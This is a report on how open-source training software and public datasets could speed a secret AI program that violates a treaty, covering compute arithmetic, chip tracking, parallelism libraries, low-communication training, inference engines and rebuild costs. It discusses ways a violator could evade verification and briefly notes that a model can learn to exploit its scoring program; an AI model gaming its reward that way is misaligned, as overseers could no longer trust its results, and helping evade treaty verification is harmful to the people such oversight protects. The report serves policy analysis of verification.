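# Open-source training software and public datasets as an aid to secret AI programs

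## What a secret AI program would need and what it could download

AI developers publish much of the software they use to build models and a good deal of the text they train them on. Anyone can copy this material, mostly for free. It ranges from general programming libraries such as PyTorch to cleaned collections of web pages containing trillions of words, and university groups, start-ups and large companies all build on it. A government or company that was secretly training powerful AI after promising not to could use it too. The parties to any future AI treaty will want to know how fast a violator could move, which depends partly on how much this material would help and whether anyone could stop the violator from using it.

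### How a large model comes about

A large language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model has billions of parameters, or weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. In pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens, and the training software adjusts the parameters after each batch to improve the predictions. Post-training then makes the model useful by training it first on worked examples of good answers, then on tasks where a program or a person can score the result.

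The arithmetic runs on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many multiplications at once. Analysts often count computing power in H100s, a model of GPU made by Nvidia. They measure the total work of a training run in FLOP, the number of individual additions and multiplications it takes. *AI 2027*, a scenario of near-future AI development, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens needs about 10^24 FLOP. An H100 in a well-run job sustains about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At that rate, a thousand H100s would take about a month to train the 10-billion-parameter model, and twenty thousand would take about a month to train GPT-4.

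### Why undeclared projects worry the drafters of agreements

Several groups have proposed that states agree to slow or halt the development of the most capable AI. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes forecasts, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The fullest draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also forbid anyone to keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s together outside a monitored site. By the arithmetic above, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to reach the lower threshold. No such agreement is in force, and Scher and colleagues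 concede that the political will for one does not exist yet.

In this report, a secret program is an AI development effort whose owner hides its existence or scale from the other parties to an agreement or from the agreement's inspectors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists three kinds of possible violator: states with hidden data centres, well-known, established AI companies, and rogue academics with few resources. The first is the main concern here, though a hidden side project at a known company would also count as a secret program.

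A violator might build the prohibited AI first, while everyone else holds back. Suspicion could also cause a treaty to fail, even if no secret program existed. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a covert project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building the AI themselves. These concerns explain the attention to verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification as the processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is keeping the rules.

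The problem gets worse over time because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which these improvements cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. If that trend continued for three years under a treaty, a hidden cluster of fixed size could do what once took 27 times as many chips. Their draft treaty therefore restricts research as well as chips.

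The covert penalty is the extra money and time a program spends, and the performance it loses, because it must stay hidden. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a state could train a model openly in one year for $1 billion, but that training in secret would take two years and $1.5 billion and produce a slightly worse model. The penalty is the extra year, the extra $500 million and the loss in quality. It excludes the first $1 billion, which the state would have spent anyway.

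Public software saves money and labour for hidden and open programs alike, but it helps hidden ones more. Without it, an open program could buy the software from a vendor or hire the people who had written it elsewhere. A hidden program would have trouble doing either and might have to write everything itself. Free downloads remove this part of the secrecy penalty.

### The inputs, one by one

A large training run draws on seven things.

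| Input | Its part in the run | Free to download? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Do the arithmetic | No |
| Power, with buildings and cooling | Keeps the chips running | No |
| Staff | Design the run, fix failures, judge results | No, though papers and code carry some of what they know |
| Training stack | All the software between the chips and the trained model | Mostly; leading companies keep their in-house versions private |
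| Corpus | The text for pretraining | Largely; licensed and private collections are exceptions |
| Post-training data | Worked examples and scored tasks | In part |
| Evaluation | Tests that show whether the model is improving | Mostly; some of the better tests are private |

Nearly everyone who writes on the subject puts chips first. *2028* (2026), a paper by the AI company Anthropic, calls access to them the most important ingredient for developing AI. The paper argues for keeping an American lead, so Anthropic has a stake in the claim, but writers with other aims agree. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that computing hardware is physical, which makes it easier to place under verifiable controls than data or algorithms. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors follow chips through the supply chain rather than rely on spotting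 secret data centres, partly because new training methods let many scattered sites work together.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) suggests that on the order of a million AI chips could go missing. Of the 20.2 million produced, 15.7 million can be traced to a company that owns them, and much of the rest could probably be traced as well. The AI Futures Project puts the number lower, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the group's 2040 scenario. The group estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips. It also estimates that a project using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems improve AI systems.

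Both remainders are small compared with the world's stock of chips but huge compared with the thresholds in the draft treaty. For example, 1.5% of 20.2 million is about 300,000 chips. If they were all H100s working well together, they would do 10^24 FLOP in under three hours, though hidden and scattered chips would not work together that well. So the decade in the AI Futures estimate must be the time for a long research effort with a shortage of chips, not for one forbidden training run. Any such estimate has to assume how much progress the hidden team gets from outside, including from published code and data.

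Chips can't be perfectly controlled either. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of US export controls. But they had to obtain and ship every chip, and the smuggling led to indictments and investigative reporting, which the estimate draws on. Copying a software library requires no shipment and leaves no comparable evidence.

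Scher cites a finding that around half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100s provide. He considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in a small test fail in a large one, and the large test needs a large cluster.

An H100 is rated at about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw about 70 megawatts. Servers, networking and cooling push the site past 100 megawatts, a load that a utility would notice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists several ways to find an undeclared site, including satellite and infrared images, suppliers' records and on-site inspections. *How to Catch a GPU* says a facility of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but does not rule out concealment.

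After chips, staff may be what secrecy makes hardest to obtain. Scher guesses that the people relevant to frontier development number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for intelligence services to watch many of them. A secret employer also has to vet its hires, because staff are more likely than buildings to give a project away. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, which discusses a secure American project, notes that a standard government background check can take months or even years. A treaty violator would face the same trade-off between vetting carefully and hiring quickly. Scher argues that once AI systems can do most AI research themselves, a project would need only computing power, not human experts.

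Secrecy may also make a program's staff less effective over time. *Thoughts on the weapon of openness* retells an argument by the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz that secret programs make early gains and then lose them, because they exchange less with other scientists and because corruption builds up where no outsider can see it. Public code partly makes up for the reduced exchange, since a hidden team can read everything the open community publishes. But the team cannot so easily ask a library's maintainers why a run keeps crashing, or have outsiders find its mistakes. Much of what makes a training run work is tacit knowledge, practical skill that nobody has written down and that is therefore hard to get from downloads.

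The other four inputs are information, and much of it is public. The training stack includes the framework in which engineers write the model, the libraries that split one run over thousands of chips, and the inference engines that run the finished model for many requests, all of which have open versions. Public web crawls and filtered editions of them are available for the corpus. Public post-training data is patchier. Scher names high-quality environments for reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) as an example of data worth securing against spread, which implies that the good ones are still worth keeping secret. Public tests are plentiful, but their questions tend to end up in training data and then inflate the model's scores, so a serious team writes some of its own.

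### Code, weights, data and papers

People use "open-source AI" to mean several different things. Open-source code is software that its owners let others copy and change. A model has open weights if its developer has put the trained parameters online, so anyone who downloads them can use the model without training it. Public data means corpora and example sets. Published research describes methods in prose and equations, which readers must implement themselves.

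This report covers code and data. Open weights raise a bigger and better-known question, since a violator might simply start from someone else's model, but the report discusses them mainly where one model writes training examples for another. A public dataset of synthetic text passes on some of the ability of the model that produced it, even to someone who never uses the weights. Research papers matter because they give people the background they need to use the code. Scher writes that if leading companies stopped publishing and leaking their methods, outsiders would be left with what the open-source community knows, "perhaps several months behind the frontier". This estimate is tentative, and he gives no measurement for it.

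### Two tests for each input

For each piece of code or data, it helps to ask how much labour and time it would take to rebuild it or switch to a substitute. It also helps to ask whether anyone could withhold it from a user through a law, a licence, a technical block, or a decision not to publish.

Inputs to an AI program are often either hard to replace or easy to withhold, but not both. PyTorch, the framework in which a large part of the field writes its models, is hard to replace. Many engineers have worked on it for years, and writing an equivalent from scratch would be slow and expensive. But it is also hard to withhold, because its licence lets anyone copy it, and copies sit on laptops, university servers and company clusters all over the world. Those copies would keep working even if the maintainers took the project offline tomorrow. A private test set is easy to withhold, because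 its owner can refuse to share it, but a competent group can write another in a few weeks or months. Advanced chips are both hard to replace and easy to withhold, which is most of the reason treaty drafts concentrate on them.

PyTorch also shows why the first test should account for substitutes. Google's JAX does much the same things. A team that lost PyTorch would more likely move its code to JAX than start over, because moving would take a fraction of the work.

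### What is out already and what comes later

Withholding PyTorch now would do little to keep existing versions from a secret program, because people already have copies, but its developers could still decide not to release next year's version. Developers could also withhold datasets that are still unfinished and techniques that no company has written up.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that OpenAI described the architecture, training recipe and data of its model GPT-3 in detail in 2020, and that Google published detailed scaling laws, which relate a model's abilities to its size, data and computation, in 2022. The paper recommends that companies return to that norm, which implies that the norm has lapsed even without a treaty. Anyone can still read the old papers. A secret program cut off from new releases would have to rely on a frozen copy, meaning software or data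 saved at one date that gets no updates. The copy's usefulness would depend on how quickly it became outdated.

### What kind of evidence there is

Nobody has published a study of a confirmed secret program at the frontier of AI, so all the evidence is indirect. Such programs may not exist. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities "likely don't exist today", although they expected this could change.

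Some of the evidence is in the code, which anyone can inspect. Estimates of the cost of rewriting it depend heavily on assumptions about wages and productivity. In controlled experiments, researchers train similar models on different datasets and compare the results, usually at a scale well below the frontier. Attempts to move software to other makes of chip show how much of it is tied to one supplier. Cases in which a company or country lost access to a tool show what people do next. Licences, export rules and draft treaties set out what someone may, on paper, withhold.

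The best evidence probably comes from training runs whose developers documented what they took from public sources and what they had to build. But those teams worked openly, so they could recruit under their own names, call a chip vendor's engineers and post bug reports when something broke. A hidden team with the same downloads would presumably do worse, and documented runs can't show how much worse.

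## What the published code does: frameworks, distributed training and inference engines

Downloading the training stack saves a team labour, mostly on a few jobs that are hard to do quickly and correctly.

### How a framework computes gradients

At each training step, the model makes predictions for a batch of text, and the software computes a single number, the loss, that measures how wrong they were. It then calculates each parameter's gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Finally, the software moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

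A model might have one parameter, w = 3, and predict an output by multiplying its input by w. For the input 2 it predicts 6. If the right answer is 5, the error is 1 and the loss, the error squared, is also 1. The software computes the gradient by working backwards from the loss. The loss changes at a rate of 2, twice the error. The error changes one for one with the prediction, and the prediction changes with w at a rate equal to the input, which is 2. Multiplying these rates gives a gradient of 4. If the software lowers w by a tenth of the gradient, to 2.6, the prediction falls to 5.2 and the loss to 0.04.

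Training a large model requires billions of gradients at every step. PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* describes how the framework computes them for any model an engineer writes. PyTorch records every operation in a graph as the program runs forwards. It then follows the graph backwards from the loss to the parameters and multiplies the rates of change along the way, as in the example. PyTorch has to save the inputs of some operations to do this. To differentiate a square, for instance, it needs the number that the program squared. Engineers call the intermediate results of the forward pass activations, and in a large model the saved ones take up a lot of memory.

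PyTorch builds a new graph at each step, so a model can contain loops and branches that change from one step to the next. Without automatic differentiation, engineers would have to derive the gradients by hand each time they changed the design. The principle is decades old, and a student can write a working version in a few hundred lines. But a replacement for PyTorch would be expensive because it would need hundreds of operations, each with a correct gradient and a fast kernel for every number format and chip the team wanted to use.

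### How a compiler speeds the program up

By default, PyTorch sends operations to the GPU one at a time. Each operation reads its inputs from the GPU's memory and writes its results back. For simple operations, the GPU spends more time moving numbers than calculating. A compiler analyzes many operations together and merges those that can share a single read and write.

JAX's *Key concepts* shows the process on a small function that scales positive numbers and maps negative ones onto an exponential curve. JAX first runs the function on a tracer, a stand-in with the shape and number format of the real data but no values. This gives JAX a list of the function's operations: a comparison, an exponential, a multiplication, a subtraction, a selection and another multiplication. JAX can transform this list into a second one that computes gradients. XLA, a compiler, then turns the operations into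 instructions for the chip. If the six operations ran separately, each would read from memory and write back to it, but a compiler can merge them into one kernel that reads each number once and writes each result once.

While tracing a function, JAX can't follow an "if" that depends on an argument's value, because a tracer holds no values. The programmer has to mark that argument as fixed, and JAX compiles the function again whenever the argument changes.

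PyTorch added a compiler in its second major version. The *torch.compiler* page explains that a component called TorchDynamo captures the operations from the running program. Another component prepares the backward pass in advance, and a third, TorchInductor, generates the code. On GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, TorchInductor relies on Triton, a language OpenAI published for writing kernels.

The compiler provides a useful but modest speedup. In *TorchTitan*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested it on a model with 8 billion parameters, using the PyTorch-based training library of the same name, built mostly by engineers at Meta. Training ran about 7% faster on 8 H100 chips and 15% faster on 128. Adding 8-bit arithmetic for part of the model raised the gain on 128 chips to 65%. A team that lost the compiler could still train, but more slowly.

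### Why one chip is not enough

Training takes far more memory than running the finished model. Most large runs use an optimizer called Adam, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. For every parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square. Most runs also use mixed precision, meaning that the chip does most of its arithmetic with 16-bit numbers but keeps a 32-bit copy of the parameters so that small changes don't vanish in rounding. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, added up the bytes:

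| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| 16-bit parameter | 2 |
| 16-bit gradient | 2 |
| 32-bit copy of the parameter | 4 |
| Running average of the gradient | 4 |
| Running average of its square | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 1.12 terabytes (TB). An H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, so this data alone would fill 14 of them. The finished model takes only 140 GB with its parameters in 16-bit form.

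Sixteen bytes per parameter is a convention, and some software stores more. The Nvidia technical report *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2026) counts gradients at 4 bytes, for a total of 18. It estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, needs nearly 13 TB of memory during training, including about 5.6 TB of activations for text 8,000 tokens long. Memory alone would therefore require more than 160 H100s.

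Training a large model quickly would require many chips anyway. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens requires 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take one H100 about 500 years.

### Splitting the work

The simplest way to use many chips is data parallelism. Each chip processes different text, and the chips average their gradients before each update. Every chip holds a full copy of the model, so each needs the full 1.12 TB. Rajbhandari and colleagues found that plain data parallelism ran out of memory above 1.4 billion parameters on the 32 GB chips of the time.

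Their remedy, ZeRO, removes the duplicates. Each chip permanently stores only a share, or shard, of the training data structures and borrows the rest when it needs them. ZeRO has three stages, and their effect on the 70-billion-parameter model with 64 chips is easy to work out:

| What the 64 chips share out | Memory per chip, before activations |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,120 GB |
| The optimizer's 12 bytes | 293 GB |
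| Those and the gradients | 155 GB |
| Those and the parameters (full sharding) | 17.5 GB |

Only full sharding fits on an H100.

Full sharding requires more communication than plain data parallelism, in which the chips sum their gradients and all receive the total. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) gives the amount each of N chips sends in this exchange as 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the data. With 140 GB of gradients and 64 chips, each chip sends about 276 GB at every step. With full sharding, the chips gather the parameters once for the forward pass and again for the backward pass, then sum the gradients and keep a shard each. Each of these three transfers moves half as much data as the exchange in plain data parallelism, so traffic rises by 50%, to about 413 GB per chip.

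On a data-centre network that carries 50 GB per second to each chip, the transfers take about 8 seconds. The 64 chips would need about a minute to calculate a step on 4 million tokens, and much of the transfer can happen during that time. Sharding is therefore worth the transfer time at this size. Liang and colleagues say that sharding alone is often enough up to about 512 GPUs, after which delays grow with the number of chips.

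Microsoft released ZeRO in its DeepSpeed library. PyTorch has its own version, FSDP (fully sharded data parallel), which TorchTitan uses by default.

#### Dividing the model itself

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer across chips. If eight chips each hold an eighth of a matrix, each does an eighth of the multiplication, and the chips then combine their results. They do this several times in every layer, so they need very fast links. When Rajbhandari and colleagues tried it across two servers on a 40-billion-parameter model, using Nvidia's training library Megatron-LM, the chips ran at less than 5% of their rated speed. Engineers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism within one server of eight GPUs.

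Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a run of consecutive layers. An 80-layer model might be split into eight stages of ten layers. The groups only exchange the results at the boundaries between stages, so slower links are enough. But the last stage waits for the first text to reach it, and the first stage sits idle while the last one finishes. To shorten the wait, the software cuts each batch into small pieces and feeds them through one after another. In a simple schedule with eight stages and m pieces, the chips are idle for 7/(m + 7) of the time, or 47% with 8 pieces and 18% with 32.

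Better schedules reduce the idle time further. When Liang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 405B on 512 H100s, a schedule that gave each group several smaller blocks of consecutive layers raised the training speed by 30%. A team that downloads the library gets such schedules ready-made.

Another method, expert parallelism, suits mixture-of-experts models. Many layers in these models contain a set of smaller networks, called experts, and each token goes through only a few of them. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model has 685 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. This saves arithmetic, but memory still has to hold every expert, so the library places different experts on different chips. At each of these layers, a small router chooses experts for each token, and the network connecting the chips carries the token to those experts and brings back the results. With so little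 calculation per token, the chips can spend most of their time waiting for data. Yan and colleagues say that unoptimized transfers can take up to 60% of the training time for a model like V3. Much of the recent work on Megatron-Core, the reusable core of Megatron-LM, goes into reducing this delay.

Context parallelism splits a single long text across chips. Liang and colleagues used it to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 262,144-token sequences with only eight H100s, though at about a seventh of the speed they got with 32,768-token sequences.

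Large runs combine these methods, and the libraries overlap in what they offer:

| Method | What the chips divide | Open libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Batches of text | All of them |
| Sharding | Parameters, gradients and optimizer values | DeepSpeed, TorchTitan, Megatron-LM |
| Tensor parallelism | Matrices within a layer | Megatron-LM, TorchTitan |
| Pipeline parallelism | Groups of layers | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed, TorchTitan |
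| Context parallelism | Long texts | Megatron-LM, TorchTitan |
| Expert parallelism | Experts | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed |

Google's MaxText does similar work for JAX, on both Google's own chips and GPUs. The programmer specifies how to distribute each array across the chips, and the XLA compiler adds the communication between them.

Liang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 256 H100s, with sharding across groups of 32 and tensor parallelism across groups of 8. Each chip processed about 1,010 tokens per second. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens would take 22 months. Peak memory was about 68 GB per chip, whereas the rule of 16 bytes per parameter gives 1.12 TB for the whole model, or less than 5 GB per chip. The rule gives only a lower limit because most of the memory went to activations, temporary copies of parameters and working space.

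The libraries overlap, so a secret program that lost one could usually move to another. Their length is a poor guide to how hard they would be to replace in full. Liang and colleagues count about 9,000 lines of code in TorchTitan, 194,000 in DeepSpeed and 269,000 in Megatron-LM, but TorchTitan is short because it relies on PyTorch for most of its functions, and the count excludes PyTorch.

### Saving progress and sharing a cluster

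Engineers use "checkpointing" for two unrelated techniques. One of them, activation checkpointing, saves memory by discarding most activations during the forward pass and recalculating them when the backward pass needs them. In an example from Rajbhandari and colleagues, it reduces the activations of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 60 GB to about 8 GB but increases computation by a third. The libraries also offer selective versions, which keep the results that took longest to compute and discard those that are quick to recompute.

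The other kind of checkpoint is a copy of the whole training state, saved to disk so that a run can resume after a failure. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the 32-bit parameters and Adam's averages come to 840 GB. If every chip had to stop while the system wrote that much data, frequent saving would waste a lot of time. PyTorch's checkpointing library can write the data in a background process while training continues. Liang and colleagues report that this cut the delay by a factor of 5 to 15 for an 8-billion-parameter model.

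A team should also be able to load a checkpoint on a different arrangement of chips from the one that saved it. If every chip saves only its own shard, the files match one arrangement, and a team that loses a server may not be able to load them on the remaining machines. PyTorch's library records where each shard belongs in the full model, so the team can load the checkpoint on another arrangement. Estimates of how much work a download saves can easily overlook this kind of feature.

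One chip that misses a scheduled exchange can leave thousands of others waiting. PyTorch includes a tool, Flight Recorder, that logs every exchange and helps engineers find the chip that missed one.

The job scheduler sits above all this. On a shared cluster, an engineer asks the scheduler for, say, 32 servers of eight GPUs. The scheduler queues the request, reserves the machines when they become free, starts the training program on each of them and records which ones it used. It can also requeue the job after a failure, and the training program then loads its last checkpoint. Slurm, an open-source scheduler whose main developer now belongs to Nvidia, does this on many supercomputers and AI clusters. A secret AI program with one cluster and one large run could manage with much simpler scripts. A scheduler would be more useful if dozens of researchers were competing for the same chips.

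### Training over slow connections

The methods so far are designed for chips that share a fast network. If the 64 chips from the earlier example had ordinary internet connections of one gigabit per second, plain data parallelism would take about 37 minutes to exchange 276 GB at every step, compared with about a minute for the calculation itself.

Low-communication training makes chips exchange data less often. In DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, several groups of chips start from the same copy of a model. Each group trains alone for hundreds of steps on its own share of the text. The groups then average the changes in their parameters. An outer optimizer treats this average as one large gradient and uses it to update the shared copy, from which every group starts again. Exchanging data every 500 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic between groups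 roughly 500-fold.

The drawback is that the copies drift apart while they train separately, so developers have to balance fewer exchanges against a worse model. Most published tests have used models much smaller than frontier models. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, released an open version called OpenDiLoCo in 2024, so the basic method is already public.

Research on decentralized training could make a treaty harder to enforce because it would let a developer replace one large cluster with many small ones. Scher gives it as an example of research that an agreement might prohibit because it would endanger verification, whether or not it improved models. He leaves open what exactly an agreement should ban.

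Such a ban would also affect legitimate work, since universities and small companies use these methods to pool their chips. But it could slow important improvements to the methods. In its basic form, DiLoCo requires every group to hold the whole training state, which is about 11 TB for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. The largest unmonitored site under the draft treaty, with 16 H100s, has 1.28 TB of memory. Scattering chips across sites also doesn't reduce the total number the violator would have to obtain.

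### Running the model

An inference engine has a different problem from a training library, because a language model writes one token at a time and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. In every layer, each earlier token has a key, which the model uses to calculate how relevant the token is, and a value, which carries the information the token contributes. Keys and values don't change once calculated, so the engine saves them in the key-value cache. Otherwise, it would have to process the whole text again for every new token.

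The cache is large. Take a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer (parallel sets of keys and values) and 128 numbers per head, each stored in 2 bytes. For every token it has to store:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or 320 KiB

The first 2 accounts for the engine saving both a key and a value. The cache for a conversation of 8,192 tokens takes up 2.5 GiB. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, and the model's parameters occupy 140 GB of it. The remaining 500 GB can hold the caches of about 186 such conversations if no memory is reserved for working space.

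Older engines wasted much of this memory. *LLM Inference Serving* (2024), a survey, explains that the length of an answer isn't known in advance. If an engine reserves one continuous block of memory for the longest possible answer, most of the block may stay empty. For example, an answer that stops after 1,024 tokens uses an eighth of a block meant for 8,192.

*Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023) introduced PagedAttention as a solution, along with the engine vLLM. The idea comes from operating systems, which divide a computer's memory into small pages and assign them to programs as needed. PagedAttention splits the cache into small blocks that can lie anywhere in memory and tracks them in a table. With 16 tokens per block, each block of the example model's cache takes 5 MiB. The engine adds a block only when the last one is full, so an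 answer wastes less than one block. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that small blocks can fill gaps between other data where a large block would not fit.

In the original tests, vLLM handled two to four times as many requests as the best earlier systems, with no loss of accuracy. By 2024 the technique had become standard, and both vLLM and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM use it. It complicates the software, because engineers have to rewrite the attention kernels to read scattered blocks. The survey describes a rival, vAttention, that avoids this by making the cache look continuous to the kernels. SGLang, another open engine, focuses on reusing the cache when many requests begin with the same text.

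Inference engines therefore have substitutes too, and the papers explain the main ideas. A capable team that lost access to vLLM could switch to another engine or write a simple one for a single model. It would probably lose some speed and would have to add support for each new model design itself.

### Why training teams need fast inference

Much of modern AI development, including training, consists of inference, which means running models. Developers have a model answer thousands of test questions to see whether it is improving. To make synthetic data, they have one model write or rewrite text for another. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce answers before it can be rewarded for them.

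An inference engine can greatly increase a model's output by serving many requests each time the chips read its parameters. The example model has 140 GB of parameters, and the chips must read all of them to generate one token. Eight H100s can together read about 27 TB per second, so a single request can't get more than about 190 tokens per second. With 100 requests at once, each with 2,000 tokens in its cache, the chips read about another 66 GB at each step but generate 100 tokens instead of one. This raises the combined limit to roughly 13,000 tokens per second. Real systems fall short of both limits, but the large gap between them remains.

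At 190 tokens per second, one server would need about 165 years to generate a trillion tokens of synthetic text. At 13,000 tokens per second, it would need less than two and a half years, and 50 such servers could finish in under three weeks. An efficient engine would help a secret program with few chips as much as additional hardware would.

#### What reinforcement-learning libraries add

In a typical round of reinforcement learning, the inference engine generates several answers to each problem in a set. A program or another model scores them. The training library then adjusts the parameters to make the better answers more likely, and the engine has to receive the new parameters before the next round. With 512 problems, 16 answers to each and 4,000 tokens per answer, the model generates about 33 million tokens. Even at the theoretical limit above, this would take one server about 42 minutes.

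The libraries that coordinate these rounds solve several problems that don't arise in ordinary pretraining. Yan and colleagues describe these problems from the training side. Answers vary greatly in length, so some chips finish early and wait for others. If the inference engine and the training library take turns on the same GPUs, each must free its memory quickly and reload later. The training library also splits the parameters in its own way, so it has to convert them to a form the engine can load.

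A subtler problem is that the two programs use different kernels, which round numbers differently. Even with identical parameters, they can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The algorithm then learns from answers in slightly different proportions than the model being trained would have produced. The problem is worse for mixture-of-experts models, because a small numerical difference can send a token to a different expert. A contributor from outside Nvidia added a remedy to Megatron-Core, in which the engine logs the experts it used for each token and the training library uses the same ones.

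ByteDance started verl, one of the best-known open libraries of this kind. Yan and colleagues list it with Slime and Nvidia's NeMo RL as systems that can run on Megatron-Core. Prime Intellect's prime-rl can run generation and training at the same time on separate machines, so neither has to wait for the other. As a result, some answers come from a slightly outdated copy of the model, and the training method has to tolerate that.

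These libraries save a team from writing much of the difficult infrastructure code, but the team would still have to find or make most of its tasks. If the scoring is badly designed, a model can learn to exploit the scoring program instead of solving the problem.

### Licences and the pace of change

The licences impose few restrictions. PyTorch and TorchTitan use a BSD licence, while JAX, MaxText, DeepSpeed, vLLM, SGLang, verl and prime-rl use Apache 2.0. Both licences allow private and commercial use and let users keep their changes to themselves. Slurm uses the GNU General Public License, which requires people who pass on a modified version to provide its source code. An organization that changes Slurm only for its own use does not have to do this.

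Several of these projects change quickly. Yan and colleagues ran their tests on the development branch of Megatron-Core 0.16 and called the results a snapshot that later releases would improve. When Liang and colleagues compared the libraries, TorchTitan's support for mixture-of-experts models was still unfinished, though Megatron-LM already had it. A list of missing features can go out of date within months, so it is a poor guide to what the open stack will lack when a treaty comes into force.

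### What the code can't show

Judged by the published code alone, a secret program looks easy to start. Yan and colleagues trained a model of DeepSeek-V3's design on 1,024 H100s at 1,412 tokens per second per chip. At that speed, the cluster would process 15 trillion tokens in about 120 days and do about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the draft treaty's threshold for banning a run. All the main software is public, and their report lists the settings.

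But people who wrote the library chose those settings, for chips that their company designs. They also forced the router to spread tokens evenly between the experts, which is not guaranteed in a real run. Without their memory savings, the model would have needed 199.5 GB per chip, far more than an H100 has. Yan and colleagues warn that "having many optimization techniques does not automatically translate into high performance". Some techniques interfere with each other, and fixing one bottleneck often exposes another.

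The best settings also depend on the hardware. On H100s, the main difficulty with this model was the traffic between servers. On GB200s, a newer Nvidia system that links 72 GPUs closely together, the traffic was manageable, but the CPUs couldn't issue instructions fast enough to keep the GPUs busy. A team with the same model and the same H100 network could copy much of the published recipe. With a different model or a mix of chips, it would have to repeatedly measure performance and adjust the settings. The report explains how to do this, but experienced engineers would identify the problems sooner.

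Published tests are also short. Liang and colleagues measured speed at the 90th step. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 3,000 steps and compared the losses to check that their methods of splitting the work didn't harm learning. These are sensible tests of a library, but training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours on about 16,000 H100s, or roughly 80 days. It is impossible to tell from the code how a team with no access to its developers would cope with a run that long, with chips failing along the way.

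## Estimates of what the software would cost to rebuild

One way to value free software is to estimate what it would cost to pay people to write it again. The economists Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou tried this for open-source software in general in *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), a working paper sponsored by the Linux Foundation. According to *The $9 Trillion Value Of Open Source*, a short summary of their work, they counted the lines of code in each widely used package, converted them into hours of work with a cost model called COCOMO II, and priced the hours with wage data from around the world. They left out operating systems.

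*The Value of Open Source Software* gives two very different figures, which Whitacre (2024) quotes and criticizes in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*. Writing all the packages once would cost $4.15 billion. If every company that uses a package had to write its own version, the total would be $8.8 trillion. For example, a library that would cost $1 million to write and is used by 2,000 companies adds $1 million to the first figure and $2 billion to the second. The second figure is much less certain. *The supply and demand side economic value of open source software* (2024) gives its range as $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion.

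Only the first figure is relevant to a single secret program, which would write each library at most once, no matter how many other people use it. Even $4.15 billion is far too high for this purpose because it covers popular packages from every field, most of which have nothing to do with training a model.

Whitacre's main objection is that without open-source software, companies would buy software from vendors instead of writing everything themselves. In an appendix, the economists assumed that one firm would rebuild each package and charge for it, and got only $177 million. The objection is strong against the $8.8 trillion estimate but weaker for a secret program, which would have trouble buying from a vendor.

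### From lines of code to years of work

COCOMO, short for Constructive Cost Model, dates from the early 1980s. COCOMO II is a later version with many adjustments, but the basic formula needs only the length of the program:

person-months = a × (thousands of lines)^b

The values of a and b depend on the kind of project. For one of middling difficulty, a is 3.0 and b is 1.12. A program of a million lines then needs

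3.0 × 1000^1.12 ≈ 6,870 person-months, or 573 person-years.

Because the exponent is above 1, doubling the length of the code more than doubles the work, multiplying it by about 2.17. The reasoning is that bigger teams spend more of their time coordinating.

OpenNN's *Source lines of code* counts 920,576 lines in the core of PyTorch 2.12.0, including the code for GPUs but not the tests or the Python layer that most users see. OpenNN is a rival library of about 37,000 lines, so its developers have an interest in making PyTorch look bulky, but they list the directories they counted, which lets anyone check the figure. A count of the whole repository, *pytorch / pytorch*, gives 1,190,840 lines of main code and 476,501 lines of tests.

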